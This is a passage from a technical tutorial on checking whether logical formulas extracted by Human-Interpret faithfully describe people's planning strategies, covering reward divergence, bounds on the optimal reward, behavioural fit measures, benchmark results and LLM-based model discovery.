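When the one-leaf participant is scored by the expected sum of the path, both standard deviations are about 19.9 points. With 10,000 rollouts, the standard error of the estimated divergence is 0.007, so the estimate for an accurate formula will almost always fall between −0.02 and 0.02. If the program scores episodes by the actual rewards on the path, the standard error can reach 0.014. Three standard errors are then about 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.05 is safe in both cases.

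A researcher who needs a smaller tolerance can run more rollouts, or run both policies on the same simulated maps so that some of the random variation cancels. If the rules that inspect one and two leaves also start with the same leaf on each map, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.28 points to 0.17.

A strict tolerance can reject a readable description that earns most of the available reward. AI-Interpret's flowchart for the version with decreasing variance consisted only of inspecting the three near nodes. It earned 28.47 points out of 30.14, a divergence of 0.055, so it would fail at τ = 0.05. After a rejection, the algorithm removes demonstrations and searches again, and it may settle on a formula that explains less of the data. Each removal can be large, because in the benchmark Human-Interpret divided the demonstrations from each cluster into only four groups, compared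 with 18 or more in the original experiments.

A tolerance of 0.06 would let that flowchart pass and would still be below the 0.068 gap between stopping at a 48 and inspecting all six leaves. The margin is thin, so with 10,000 rollouts the test would miss that wrong description about once in 23 runs. With 100,000, it would almost never do so.

### Ranking candidates by closeness

The δ filter also needs attention because AI-Interpret applies it before the acceptance test. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder say they changed the algorithm only by replacing the ratio with the divergence, and they kept δ at 0.025. They do not say how the filter ranks formulas after this change.

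The new acceptance test comes too late if the filter still favours the highest reward. In the earlier example where the search lost the one-leaf participant's stops, the filter would still keep only "leaves until a 48 appears". The acceptance test would correctly reject that formula, with a divergence of 0.57, and the algorithm would then remove more data. The same formula could be selected again in the next round, and the search could end by reporting that the vocabulary is inadequate, even though it had found the right formula at the start. A filter that favoured the lowest signed divergence would err in the opposite direction by keeping whichever formula earned least.

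The filter should instead rank formulas by how close their rewards are to the interpreted policy's. Writing D(f) for the absolute divergence of a formula, it should keep f if

D(f) ≤ D_min + δ,

where D_min is the smallest absolute divergence among the candidates. The three candidates in that example have divergences of 0, 0.50 and 0.57, so with δ = 0.025 only the accurate formula remains.

The algorithm can still favor simple formulas in this version. Suppose a cluster follows the leaf formula, and the search produces the same four candidates as in the example with the optimal demonstrator.

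| Formula | Predicates | Absolute divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Not inspected | 1 | 0.158 |
| Not inspected AND is a leaf | 2 | 0.068 |
| Not inspected AND is a leaf AND no 48 seen yet | 3 | 0 |
| A longer formula that also settles ties optimally | 5 or more | 0.007 |

With δ = 0.025, the last two pass the filter, and the algorithm picks the one with three predicates. δ now equals 0.025 × 39.97 ≈ 1 point for every cluster, so the room for simplification no longer shrinks when people plan badly. When the demonstrator is optimal, D(f) equals one minus the reward ratio, and the filter keeps the same formulas as AI-Interpret's original filter.

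AI-Interpret's lower threshold of α − δ lets it accept simpler formulas that pass the filter. The corresponding threshold for the reward gap is τ + δ. With the benchmark settings, this is 0.225, or 9 points, which is still strict enough to reject "two leaves" as a description of the participant who inspects one leaf.

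## Finding or approximating the optimal reward

Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder note that reward divergence requires the modeller, or the algorithm, to compute the optimal policy for the task or at least know an approximation of it. However, the test uses only that policy's expected reward, J*, so a user of Human-Interpret has to type in just one number, whereas AI-Interpret needed the whole optimal policy to produce its demonstrations.

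Users can easily enter the wrong value for the optimal reward because the documentation describes it in two ways. The parameter list defines it as the average reward of the optimal policy, which is 39.97 in the planning task. The installation instructions call it the "maximum reward obtainable", which a new user could take to mean 60, the largest possible sum along a path (4 + 8 + 48).

### Working backwards from the last decision

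For a task as small as this one, dynamic programming gives J* exactly. It starts with the states in which the chooser has inspected every node, where stopping is the only option left. Then it moves to the states with one blank node, then two, and so on back to the empty map. The value of each state s is the better of two options:

V(s) = max(value of stopping in s, the best over all blank nodes of [−1 + average of V(next state)]).

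A reduced version of the task, in which the chooser may inspect at most two leaves, is small enough to solve by hand, starting with the second decision.

| First leaf | Value of stopping | Value of inspecting another leaf | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | −1 + 48 = 47 | Stop |
| 24 | 24 | −1 + ¼ × 48 + ¾ × 24 = 29 | Inspect |
| −24 or −48 | 0 | −1 + 18 = 17 | Inspect |

The value of the first inspection is then −1 + ¼ × 48 + ¼ × 29 + ½ × 17 = 26.75. Stopping at once is worth 0, so J* for the reduced task is 26.75. This is slightly more than the 26.5 earned by always inspecting two leaves, because the optimal policy avoids the second inspection fee whenever the first leaf holds a 48.

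Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder did the same for the full task and took J* from the computed value of the best first action. Symmetry can reduce the full count of 5¹² states to about 8.9 million distinct ones, because the three branches are interchangeable and so are the two leaves of each fork. But each extra node multiplies the full count by five, so a map with 20 nodes has about 95 trillion states.

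### Bounds from below and above

For larger tasks, researchers have to approximate. Bayesian Metalevel Policy Search (BMPS), which Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder describe as an alternative to dynamic programming, estimates what each inspection is worth without working through everything that could follow. It combines three simpler quantities:

estimated value = w₁ × (gain if the chooser stops right after this inspection) + w₂ × (gain from knowing the whole map) + w₃ × (gain from knowing every path through this node) − w₄ × fee.

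The first three weights add up to 1. The program tries different weights in simulation and keeps the ones that earn the most. It always makes the inspection with the highest estimated value, and stops when none is worth its fee.

At the start of the planning task, the three gains are as follows.

| Node | Stop right after | Know every path through it | Know the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 18 | 19.5 | 45.35 |
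| Near node | 1.5 | 28.5 | 45.35 |

The middle column ranks the near node first because the paths through it include two leaves, even though inspecting it is nearly useless. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul and colleagues report this bias towards nodes where many paths meet. They reduce it by subtracting the cost of every inspection assumed in calculating a gain, not just the cost of the next one.

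The expected reward of any policy is a lower bound on J*, whether the policy comes from the search, from ordinary reinforcement learning or from a rule that someone thought of. In the planning task, the leaf formula gives a lower bound of 39.68 without any search. A researcher who compares many policies by simulation should re-estimate the best one's reward with fresh rollouts, because the highest of many noisy averages is probably an overestimate.

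Making the task easier gives an upper bound on the optimal reward, J*. If the chooser could always take a path worth 60 without fees, the reward would be 60, so J* is at most 60. Revealing the whole map without fees and letting the chooser pick the best path gives a tighter bound. The average reward is then 45.35 points, which is the 33.35 earned after fees by inspecting all 12 nodes, plus the 12 points in fees. The bound can be lowered to 44.35, because a policy that inspects nothing earns 0 and any other policy incurs at least one 1-point fee.

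The free-map bound also takes little computation to estimate for large maps. A program can generate random maps, find the best path on each with all the rewards visible, and average the results. So even without dynamic programming, one can show in a few minutes that J* in the planning task lies between 39.68 and 44.35.

### How far the methods reach

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder wrote in 2021 that standard methods could not handle tasks with more than 20 to 30 nodes. Consul and colleagues measured the limits of several approximate methods by giving each eight hours.

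| Method | Largest task, in nodes |
|---|---|
| BMPS | 36 |
| Looking one inspection ahead | 180 |
| BMPS, choosing a goal first | 180 |
| BMPS, choosing a goal first and merging nodes | 540 |
| Looking one inspection ahead, choosing a goal first | 2,520 |

Choosing a goal first splits the problem in two. The policy inspects only the possible destinations until it settles on one, and then only the nodes on the way there. Merging several nodes into one with their combined reward distribution makes the gains faster to compute without changing them.

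The split can lower the estimate of J*. It lost 2.5 per cent of the reward when the destinations varied much more than the routes to them (standard deviations of 100 and 120, compared with 46 for the longest route). It lost 10 per cent when the destinations' standard deviations were only 12 and 15.

One of their tasks shows how bad a lower bound on the optimal reward can be. Every route to a destination passed through a node with a 10 per cent chance of carrying a reward of −1,500, and each inspection cost 10. A policy that kept its first choice of goal earned −80.38 on average. Ordinary BMPS earned 39.29, and a policy that could switch goals after finding the −1,500 earned 51.33. A researcher who had only the first policy would have put a negative number in the denominator of the reward divergence.

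Measuring from a baseline helps here too. Someone who inspects nothing earns −100 on average in this task, because the destinations are worth 50 and the trap subtracts 150. Ordinary BMPS is 23 per cent below the best policy in raw reward, but only 8 per cent below it when both rewards are measured from −100.

*An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (Heindrich, Consul and Lieder, 2023) later extended the approximate methods to harder tasks, in which inspections return noisy readings and a chooser may want to check the same node several times. Its method looks one inspection ahead and calculates how likely the next reading is to change the choice of path. On maps with 36 to 90 nodes, it took 0.03 seconds per choice and earned more than a tree search that took 14 seconds.

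Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, adapted that method to a decision a financial institution had faced. The chooser pays experts to rate projects on several criteria. With three projects, two criteria, two experts and ratings from 1 to 5, the chooser has only 12 possible questions, but the paper's formula gives 6¹² states, or about 2.2 billion.

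These methods find good policies but don't show how far those policies are from the optimum. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, study choosers who don't know the reward probabilities in advance, and call their solutions "necessarily approximate". *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) likewise describes metalevel problems as often computationally intractable. For most tasks larger than the Mouselab maps, researchers should therefore expect to work with bounds on the optimal reward.

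### What an error in J* does to the test

Suppose the researcher's estimate is c × J*. The test then accepts a formula if

|J(π_f) − J(π)| / (c × J*) ≤ τ, which is the same as |J(π_f) − J(π)| / J* ≤ cτ.

The real tolerance is cτ. An estimate that is too low makes the test stricter, and one that is too high makes it more lenient, always in direct proportion. For the planning task at τ = 0.2, the estimates so far have these effects:

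| Estimate of J* | Where it comes from | c | Permitted gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.17 | AI-Interpret's flowchart | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| 39.68 | Leaf formula | 0.99 | 7.9 |
| 39.97 | Dynamic programming | 1 | 8.0 |
| 44.35 | Free map, minus one fee | 1.11 | 8.9 |
| 60 | Largest path sum | 1.50 | 12.0 |

Using the flowchart's reward shrinks the allowance by only 2 per cent, which matters little because the choice of 0.2 was itself arbitrary. Using 60 is a serious problem because the two-leaf rule then passes with a divergence of 0.16, even though it wrongly describes the one-leaf participant and has a gap of 9.5 points.

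Researchers who have only a lower bound L and an upper bound U should report the verdict under both. If L is positive, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the gap is at most τ × L, the formula passes whatever J* is.
- If the gap is more than τ × U, the formula fails whatever J* is.
- If the gap lies in between, the bounds are too loose to decide.

With bounds of 39.68 and 44.35 on J*, only gaps between 7.9 and 8.9 points remain undecided, and the two-leaf rule clearly fails. With bounds of 39.17 and 60, the undecided range runs from 7.8 to 12 points and includes that rule's gap. The researcher can then look for a better bound or report that the verdict depends on J*. If the test measures rewards from a baseline, the baseline's reward must first be subtracted from both bounds.

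An error in J* does not affect which formula comes closest to the interpreted policy, because every candidate's gap has the same denominator. It does change the width of the δ filter, by the same factor c. A researcher who can set the threshold directly in points, for example by deciding that a gap of 2 points is too large, does not need J* for the test, but that threshold applies to only one task.

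### When the reward function is unknown or wrong

The calculations so far assume that participants care only about the points and fees set by the experimenters, but a participant may also dislike the effort of clicking. Suppose a participant inspects leaves until one is positive, accepting a 24 as readily as a 48. By the experimenters' scoring, this strategy earns 33.1 points, compared with 39.7 for the leaf formula. If the effort of each click is as bad for the participant as losing 6 points, each click subtracts 7 points once the 1-point fee is included. The participant's strategy is then worth 21.3 points and the leaf formula 20.0. The strategy that looked impatient is therefore the better of the two for this participant. The optimum of 39.97 is for maximizing the experimenters' score, which isn't this participant's goal.

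The wrong reward function can also make a bad description look good. Inspecting all 12 nodes earns 33.35 by the experimenters' scoring, within 0.3 points of this participant's score, so it would pass as a description of the participant's strategy at any practical tolerance. By the participant's own scoring, the two strategies are about 60 points apart.

Outside the laboratory, the reward function may be unknown, which leaves J* undefined. A researcher can try to infer the rewards from a person's choices, but if the person chooses imperfectly, this requires an assumption about how they err. A common assumption is that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

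Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person makes a choice that is 3 points worse than the best one. Under the true reward function, that choice has probability at most exp(−3β), which is 0.74 for β = 0.1 but only 0.05 for β = 1. A method that assumes the higher value will therefore favor some other reward function under which the mistake looks sensible. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the method assumes.

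Their remedy is to calibrate β on tasks where the rewards are known. In simulated grid worlds, they calibrated it on five responses for each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more responses. When the simulated people chose badly, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and nearly as well as using the true β. Calibration also helped when the simulated people made systematic errors, such as giving too little weight to later rewards.

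However, a single number cannot represent every habit. Under the planning task's real rewards, a leaf is a better first click than a near node, so the model gives the leaf a higher probability at every β above zero. If a participant always inspects the three near nodes, the model can only treat the person as nearly random, which misses the pattern in the clicks, or infer that near nodes are especially valuable, which mistakes the habit for a goal.

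*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a way to separate the two. The researcher chooses which parts of the model to fix as a standard, such as the reward function, and infers only the rest, such as biased beliefs or a reluctance to process information. J* is then part of the standard. In the planning task, it is the best possible score under the experimenters' rules, and a participant who falls short of it has not necessarily made a mistake by their own standards.

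A reward function can be useful for rejecting formulas even if it is doubtful. If a formula's reward differs from the interpreted policy's by more than rollout error can explain, this proves that the two policies differ, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the demonstrator's goals. A researcher who is unsure of the reward function can therefore score the policies under several, for instance with fees of 1 and 7. Scoring with a fee of 7 would reject the 12-node rule that was accepted with a fee of 1.

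Passing under all of the reward functions is weaker evidence, as with any test that compares only rewards. When no reward function is credible, the researcher has to use behavioural measures, which compare choices directly and need neither rewards nor J*.

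## Checking that the formula reproduces the behaviour

A participant who never clicks earns almost the same reward as one who inspects all six near and middle nodes, so either strategy passes the reward test as a description of the other. A researcher has to compare the participants' choices to tell the strategies apart.

### Counting the actions that agree

The simplest comparison is action agreement, the share of one policy's actions that the other policy also allows. Either policy can supply the actions, so each pair of policies has two agreement figures.

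A demonstrator who inspects leaves until a 48 appears takes 4.29 actions per episode on average, counting the final stop. The formula "not inspected AND is a leaf" allows all of the demonstrator's clicks but forbids stopping while any leaf is uninspected, which the demonstrator does in 76 per cent of episodes. The formula therefore allows 82 per cent of the demonstrator's actions. The formula's policy always takes seven actions, and on average 2.71 of its clicks come after a 48 has appeared. The demonstrator's strategy forbids those clicks, so it allows 61 per cent of the policy's actions.

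| Demonstrator | Formula | Reward divergence | Demonstrator's actions that the formula allows | Formula's actions that the demonstrator's strategy allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves until a 48 appears | All six leaves | 0.07 | 82% | 61% |
| All 12 nodes | Leaves until a 48 appears | 0.16 | 33% | 77% |
| No inspection | Three near and three middle nodes | 0.002 | 0% | 14% |

All three formulas pass the reward test at τ = 0.2. The pair with the closest rewards has the least behaviour in common, since the two strategies share only one action, stopping after the sixth click.

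A researcher needs both figures because a vague formula can score perfectly on one of them. A formula that allows every action agrees with everything anyone does. One description in Human-Interpret's benchmark output allowed people to stop, or to click on some random nodes and then stop. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder report that all of the people's actions agreed with it, and that the two directions averaged 0.53 when measured against the cluster's softmax policy. Since the description allows everything, one of those two figures must have been 1, so the other was about 0.06, which means that random actions hardly ever matched what the softmax policy would have done.

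### Likelihood and Kullback–Leibler divergence

The formula search already uses likelihood, which penalises vague formulas because a formula that allows more actions gives each of them a lower probability. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities, because multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives a number too small to handle conveniently.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a related measure for two policies whose probabilities are both known. In a single state, the divergence from the demonstrator's policy π to the formula's policy π_f is

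D(π ‖ π_f) = Σₐ π(a | s) × ln(π(a | s) / π_f(a | s)).

The divergence between two policies at a given state is zero when they assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. To compare whole policies, we average it over the states that the first policy visits. Swapping the policies gives a different number. Three formulas show this for a demonstrator who starts each episode by clicking one of the six leaves, each with equal probability.

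| Formula allows | D(demonstrator ‖ formula) | D(formula ‖ demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|
| Any leaf | 0 | 0 |
| Any node | ln 2 = 0.69 | Infinite |
| The two leaves of the first branch | Infinite | ln 3 = 1.10 |

With the demonstrator first, the divergence penalises a formula for forbidding things the demonstrator does. "Any node" has a divergence of only 0.69, for being too broad, but the formula for two leaves gives zero probability to the other four leaves, and dividing by zero makes its divergence infinite. With the formula first, the divergence penalises a formula for allowing things the demonstrator never does. "Any node" now has the infinite divergence, because half of its clicks go to near and middle nodes.

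Likelihood corresponds to the direction with the demonstrator first. The average log-likelihood per action, over a long record, is

−(entropy of the demonstrator's choices) − D(demonstrator ‖ formula).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. For six equally probable leaves it is ln 6 = 1.79, so "any node" has an average log-likelihood of −1.79 − 0.69 = −2.48, which is the logarithm of 1/12. The entropy is the same for every formula, so the formula with the highest likelihood also has the smallest divergence. If a formula forbids something that the demonstrator did, its likelihood is zero and its divergence is infinite.

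Calculating the other direction requires the demonstrator's own probabilities, which a few recorded clicks do not provide. Researchers can calculate it for a program or a model fitted to people, but not for the people themselves.

### Adding an error policy

People make stray clicks, so almost any short formula forbids something in their records. Human-Interpret's error rate, ε, is the weight it gives to an error policy, which chooses at random among the forbidden actions. The mixture of the description and the error policy assigns

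(1 − ε) / (number of allowed actions) to each allowed action, and
ε / (number of forbidden actions) to each forbidden one.

Suppose a participant inspects two leaves, finds no 48, and then clicks on a near node. The leaf formula allows the first two clicks but counts the third as an error. Four leaves are still blank at that point, so the formula forbids 7 of the 11 available actions: clicking any of the six near and middle nodes, and stopping.

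| Click | Actions of the same kind | Probability at ε = 0.1 | Probability at ε = 0.3 | Probability under random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf (allowed) | 6 | 0.150 | 0.117 | 1/13 = 0.077 |
| Leaf (allowed) | 5 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| Near node (forbidden) | 7 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 1/11 = 0.091 |
| All three clicks | | 0.00039 | 0.00070 | 0.00058 |

At ε = 0.1, random choice fits this record better than the leaf formula does, because one error in three clicks is far above the assumed error rate. At ε = 0.3, the leaf formula fits slightly better. It fits best at ε = 1/3, the share of forbidden clicks in the record. Longer records distinguish the two more clearly. For example, if the participant's next click is on another leaf, the leaf formula fits better than random choice even at ε = 0.1.

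Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder give each cluster its own error rate, which indicates how well the formula describes that cluster. At the start of an episode, the leaf formula forbids 7 of the 13 actions. If the error rate ε is 7/13 (54 per cent), every action has a probability of 1/13 and the formula is no better than random choice. A formula with an error rate near that level explains very little.

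With an error policy, likelihood can also distinguish the two leaf strategies that the reward test confuses. For the demonstrator who stops at a 48, the formula for all six leaves fits best with ε = 0.18, the share of the demonstrator's actions that it forbids. Even then, its log-likelihood is about 3.5 lower per episode than that of the correct formula, so a typical episode multiplies the odds in favour of the correct formula by about 33, and four typical episodes multiply them by more than a million.

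The error policy treats all forbidden actions as random slips, which can hide a pattern. In this example, all the "errors" are stops, and every one follows a 48. A researcher who looked only at ε = 0.18 might conclude that the demonstrator tries to inspect every leaf but is slightly careless. Listing the states where the errors occur would reveal the missing rule.

### What the benchmark found

Human-Interpret chose the number of clusters in the benchmark with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

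BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L,

where k is the number of free parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood. Lower is better in this form. An extra parameter is worthwhile if it multiplies the likelihood of all the data by more than √n. With 5,400 click sequences as the observations, the threshold is about 73, which is easy to reach if even a small group of people behaves differently from the rest. The instructions for reproducing the published strategies fix the number of clusters at 17.

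Human-Interpret can return different strategies on different runs, so the full method runs it ten times and keeps a strategy only if at least seven runs found it. To evaluate this rule, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder ran Human-Interpret 21 times and examined the possible sets of ten runs. They counted a strategy as genuine if it was among the 79 that Jain and colleagues had catalogued by hand from the same data.

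The 21 runs produced 21 distinct strategies, of which ten were genuine. A typical set of ten runs output five strategies, and four of them were genuine. The main scores follow from these counts:

- Precision, the share of output strategies that are genuine, is 4/5 = 80 per cent.
- Recall, the share of genuine strategies that the method outputs, is 4/10 = 40 per cent.
- Accuracy, the share of all 21 strategies that the method correctly keeps or drops, is (4 + 10)/21 = 67 per cent.

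The preprint swaps the labels of the first two in its results table and also mislabels the 80 per cent as recall in its discussion. The journal version corrects both errors.

The recall figure is generous because its denominator contains only the ten genuine strategies that at least one run had found. The method output 4 of the 79 strategies in the whole catalogue, or 5 per cent. The paper's tiny standard errors also need care. The researchers chose the threshold of seven on 70 per cent of the sets and tested it on the rest, but all the sets draw on the same 21 runs of the same data. The errors show that the result hardly depends on which of these runs one picks, but they do not indicate how well the method would do on another experiment.

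Coverage of behaviour looks much better than coverage of the catalogue, because a few strategies are very common. The four genuine strategies account for 51 per cent of people's planning operations (their clicks and stops), based on the frequencies from the manual analysis. Two of them, searching the leaves for the best outcome and not planning at all, make up almost all of that share.

These are the five descriptions and their scores:

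| Description | Frequency | Frequency by hand | Agreement with the cluster's model | People's actions allowed | Fit to people's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves until a 48 appears, neighbours together | 31% | 0.36% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Leaves until a 48 appears | 16.7% | 36.6% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Do not click | 22.6% | 13.2% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| All leaves, neighbours together | 6.3% | – | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
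| Any action | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth column shows action agreement averaged over both directions, each estimated from 10,000 rollouts. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder call this measure formula–cluster fit and report a mean of 84 per cent.

The last column shows the average probability that a description assigns to people's actions, divided by the average it would assign if they followed it perfectly. The division is necessary because even perfect followers are hard to predict. Someone who follows the leaf formula exactly takes actions with an average probability of only 0.46, since the formula does not specify which of several blank leaves comes next. The researchers report a mean fit of 70 per cent, or 66 per cent when larger clusters count for more. The five descriptions in the table average 63 per cent, or 54 per cent without "any action", which trivially scores 100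 per cent.

These figures come from the same clicks that formed the clusters, so they probably overstate how well the descriptions would predict new episodes. Averaging probabilities also favours overconfident descriptions. Suppose a person stops immediately in 60 per cent of episodes and clicks one particular leaf first in the others. A description with exactly these probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but "always stop" scores 0.6. Log-likelihood would rank the accurate description first.

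The manual analysis fitted people's behaviour better than the automatic method. Its strategies gave each action an average probability of 0.43 (3.9 times the figure for random choice), compared with 0.31 (3.0 times) for the automatic descriptions. But the manual analysis took about 120 days, while the automatic method took 20: roughly two weeks to understand the task and write the predicates, five days of computing on a cluster that ran hundreds of jobs in parallel, and a day to analyse the output. The automatic method produced 5 descriptions, one of them false, compared with 79 from the manual analysis.

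A behavioural measure can expose errors in the catalogue as well as in the formula. The manual analysis put the strategy of inspecting neighbouring leaves together at 0.36 per cent, but Human-Interpret assigned 31 per cent of the data to it. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder found that this description fitted the actions in question significantly better than the catalogue's strategies had. They suspect that the manual analysis counted most of these episodes under the more general strategy of searching the leaves in any order.

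### Where the errors came from

The false strategy, fourth in the table, probably lost its rule for stopping early when the search discarded demonstrations. The vote across ten runs still selected this strategy, so the researchers conclude that the vocabulary must have been unable to express the discarded behaviour.

This suggests that the missing rule was the one about finding the second-highest reward twice in a row, which the vocabulary could not express, rather than "stop at a 48", which it could express and which two of the other descriptions use. People used the former rule in about 6 per cent of trials, close to the false strategy's frequency of 6.3 per cent, though the match may be a coincidence. The reward test could not have caught either omission, because stopping after two 24s in a row earns within 1.3 points of inspecting all six leaves, a divergence of 0.03, whether or not the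 person also stops at a 48.

The false description does score poorly on behavioural measures. It allows only 61 per cent of people's actions, an implied error rate of 39 per cent. Its agreement with the cluster's model is 0.73, close to the 0.72 average of the two figures calculated earlier for a formula without the rule "stop at a 48".

The vote across runs could not remove this strategy because the same fault kept recurring. In the 21 runs, the false description appeared in 18 clusters. Of the genuine strategies, clicking all the near nodes appeared in only three clusters, and best-first and depth-first search appeared in seven each. Voting filters out rare strategies, including ones that people really use, and keeps any mistake that the method makes consistently.

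"Do not click" failed differently. Its fit to the people's behaviour was only 0.26. The description allows only stopping, and people stop exactly once per episode. If 46 per cent of their actions were stops, they made about 1.2 clicks per episode on average. One click on a leaf is worth 17 points, so these people may have earned far more than the description does. The reward test found no gap because it compares the description with the cleaned policy, which never clicks either.

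The search discarded a third of the generated demonstrations, but people's actions that correspond to them still count towards a strategy's frequency. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder give this as the main reason most of the automatic frequencies are higher than the manual ones. They estimate that the method disregarded at most about 30 per cent of people's own actions.

After a formula passes the reward test, Human-Interpret rewrites it as a step-by-step procedure and removes predicates one at a time when this makes people's actions more probable under the procedure. The description that a psychologist reads may therefore imply different behaviour from the formula that passed. The behavioural figures are more relevant here because they apply to the finished description.

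The researchers propose keeping a person in the loop to supply missing predicates. The program would use likelihood, which also scores the formulas, to list the episodes that a description explains hardly better than random choice does. A researcher would study these episodes, add predicates for whatever pattern they contain, and run the search again, stopping when the share of such episodes no longer falls. Nobody has yet tested this version on the benchmark.

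### Programs scored by how well they predict choices

Human-Interpret searches for formulas that fit generated demonstrations, and uses people's own clicks again only towards the end. Several newer methods score every candidate on the recorded choices from the start. They use large language models (LLMs) to write the candidates as short computer programs.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, which repeatedly asks an LLM to improve earlier programs and keeps the better versions. They applied it to data from three species performing a classic reward-learning task. For each species, the resulting programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models.

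Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a successor to FunSearch on repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Their data covered 411 people, who made 129,087 choices against 15 simple programs, and four LLMs that played the same opponents. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. This game is an extreme case of equal rewards because every strategy, even playing rock every time, averages two thirds of a point per round against an opponent who plays at random. The opponents in the experiment had exploitable habits, so win rates varied, but the researchers point out that win rates show trends and do not explain them.

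The search scored each program on the likelihood it gave to choices held back from fitting, and on Halstead effort, which estimates how long a programmer would need to understand the code from the number of operators and operands it contains. BIC would not have helped to find readable programs, because every candidate had the same number of parameters and the same data, and so the same penalty. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best simple program for people did. Wang and colleagues warn that programs chosen for their predictions may not match the causes of the behaviour.

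*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third method, ROTE, in which an LLM observes a few of an agent's actions and writes many possible Python programs for that agent. ROTE then weights each program by its likelihood and a preference for short code. Its error model resembles Human-Interpret's, but each program predicts exactly one action, which would be awkward in the planning task. The predicted action has probability 1 − ε, and the others share ε. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. For someone who picks among six equally good leaves, any such program would get the first click wrong five times out of six. Averaging many programs would reduce the problem but not remove it.

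ROTE needs no reward function. In a grid world where people acted out ten scripts, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks, it predicted their next actions about as accurately as human observers did. It did better than the observers on some repetitive patterns and worse on others, including a clockwise patrol. The most useful test for judging descriptions used agents that followed hand-written programs. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of an agent's behaviour, moved the agent to a different map, and used the same inferred programs to predict its next ten actions. A description that fits only the quirks of one map would do badly on this test. ROTE's accuracy fell, but it still outperformed every rival method.

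LLM-written programs can include conditions that nobody put in a vocabulary, such as one about the second-highest reward, but this freedom also makes it easier to get a good score illegitimately. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built DisCo, which fits each program to the first half of a participant's choices and scores it by BIC on the second half. One component rejects programs that use random numbers, future events, or the choice they are meant to predict. Another removes redundant parameters.

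On a planning task with 548 participants, one version of the search with both components reached an average BIC of 221. Without them, the average improved to 158 but varied widely between runs. In that condition, 17.8 per cent of the accepted programs gave different predictions for identical inputs, and 2.5 per cent used the actual choice, so the better score was at least partly an artefact. The same could happen with a logical formula if the program evaluated a predicate such as "this node holds a 48" on nodes the participant had not yet inspected.

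*Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) adds a check that works for any kind of description. After choosing a model by BIC, the researchers simulate it and compare the simulated data with the real data. In the planning task, one could compare the number of clicks per episode, the share of clicks on leaves, and what people had found just before they stopped. The formula for all six leaves would always produce six clicks, an obvious mismatch if the participants average about three.

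Even perfect reproduction does not settle which rule someone used. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They had an LLM propose small edits to a correct program, and kept an edited program only if its output matched the person's wrong answer exactly. This method could explain 49 per cent of the wrong answers they considered. The median explained answer had two different programs that reproduced it exactly.

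LeGris and colleagues also measured how much of their result came from the method itself. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, programs for people's errors were 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct ones, a possible sign that people oversimplify. The editing procedure tends to shorten programs regardless, and it shortened them by 5.2 per cent when the researchers ran it on correct answers. They therefore attributed only the difference of 13.9 percentage points to the errors. Human-Interpret has a similar bias, since it favours short formulas and discards whatever they cannot cover. A researcher could measure that bias by simulating a demonstrator with a known strategy and checking how much of that strategy the search recovers.

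### A checklist for an extracted formula

1. Compare the rewards. An absolute reward divergence above the tolerance is a reason to reject the formula, but a small one is only weak evidence in its favour.
2. Simulate the formula and the interpreted policy, and calculate action agreement in both directions. Look at stops separately, because there is only one per episode and a high average can hide them.
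3. Score the formula on the people's own choices, in episodes that the search did not use. A good fit to a cleaned policy is not enough.
4. Compare its likelihood with that of random choice and of a few simple rival formulas, and report the error rate it needs.
5. List the states in which people did what the formula forbids. If these have something in common, a rule or a predicate is probably missing.
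6. Find out how many demonstrations the search discarded, and read some of them.
7. Check that every predicate uses only information the demonstrator had at the time.
8. Run the same search on simulated records from a strategy you already know, including one that plans badly, and see whether it comes back intact.
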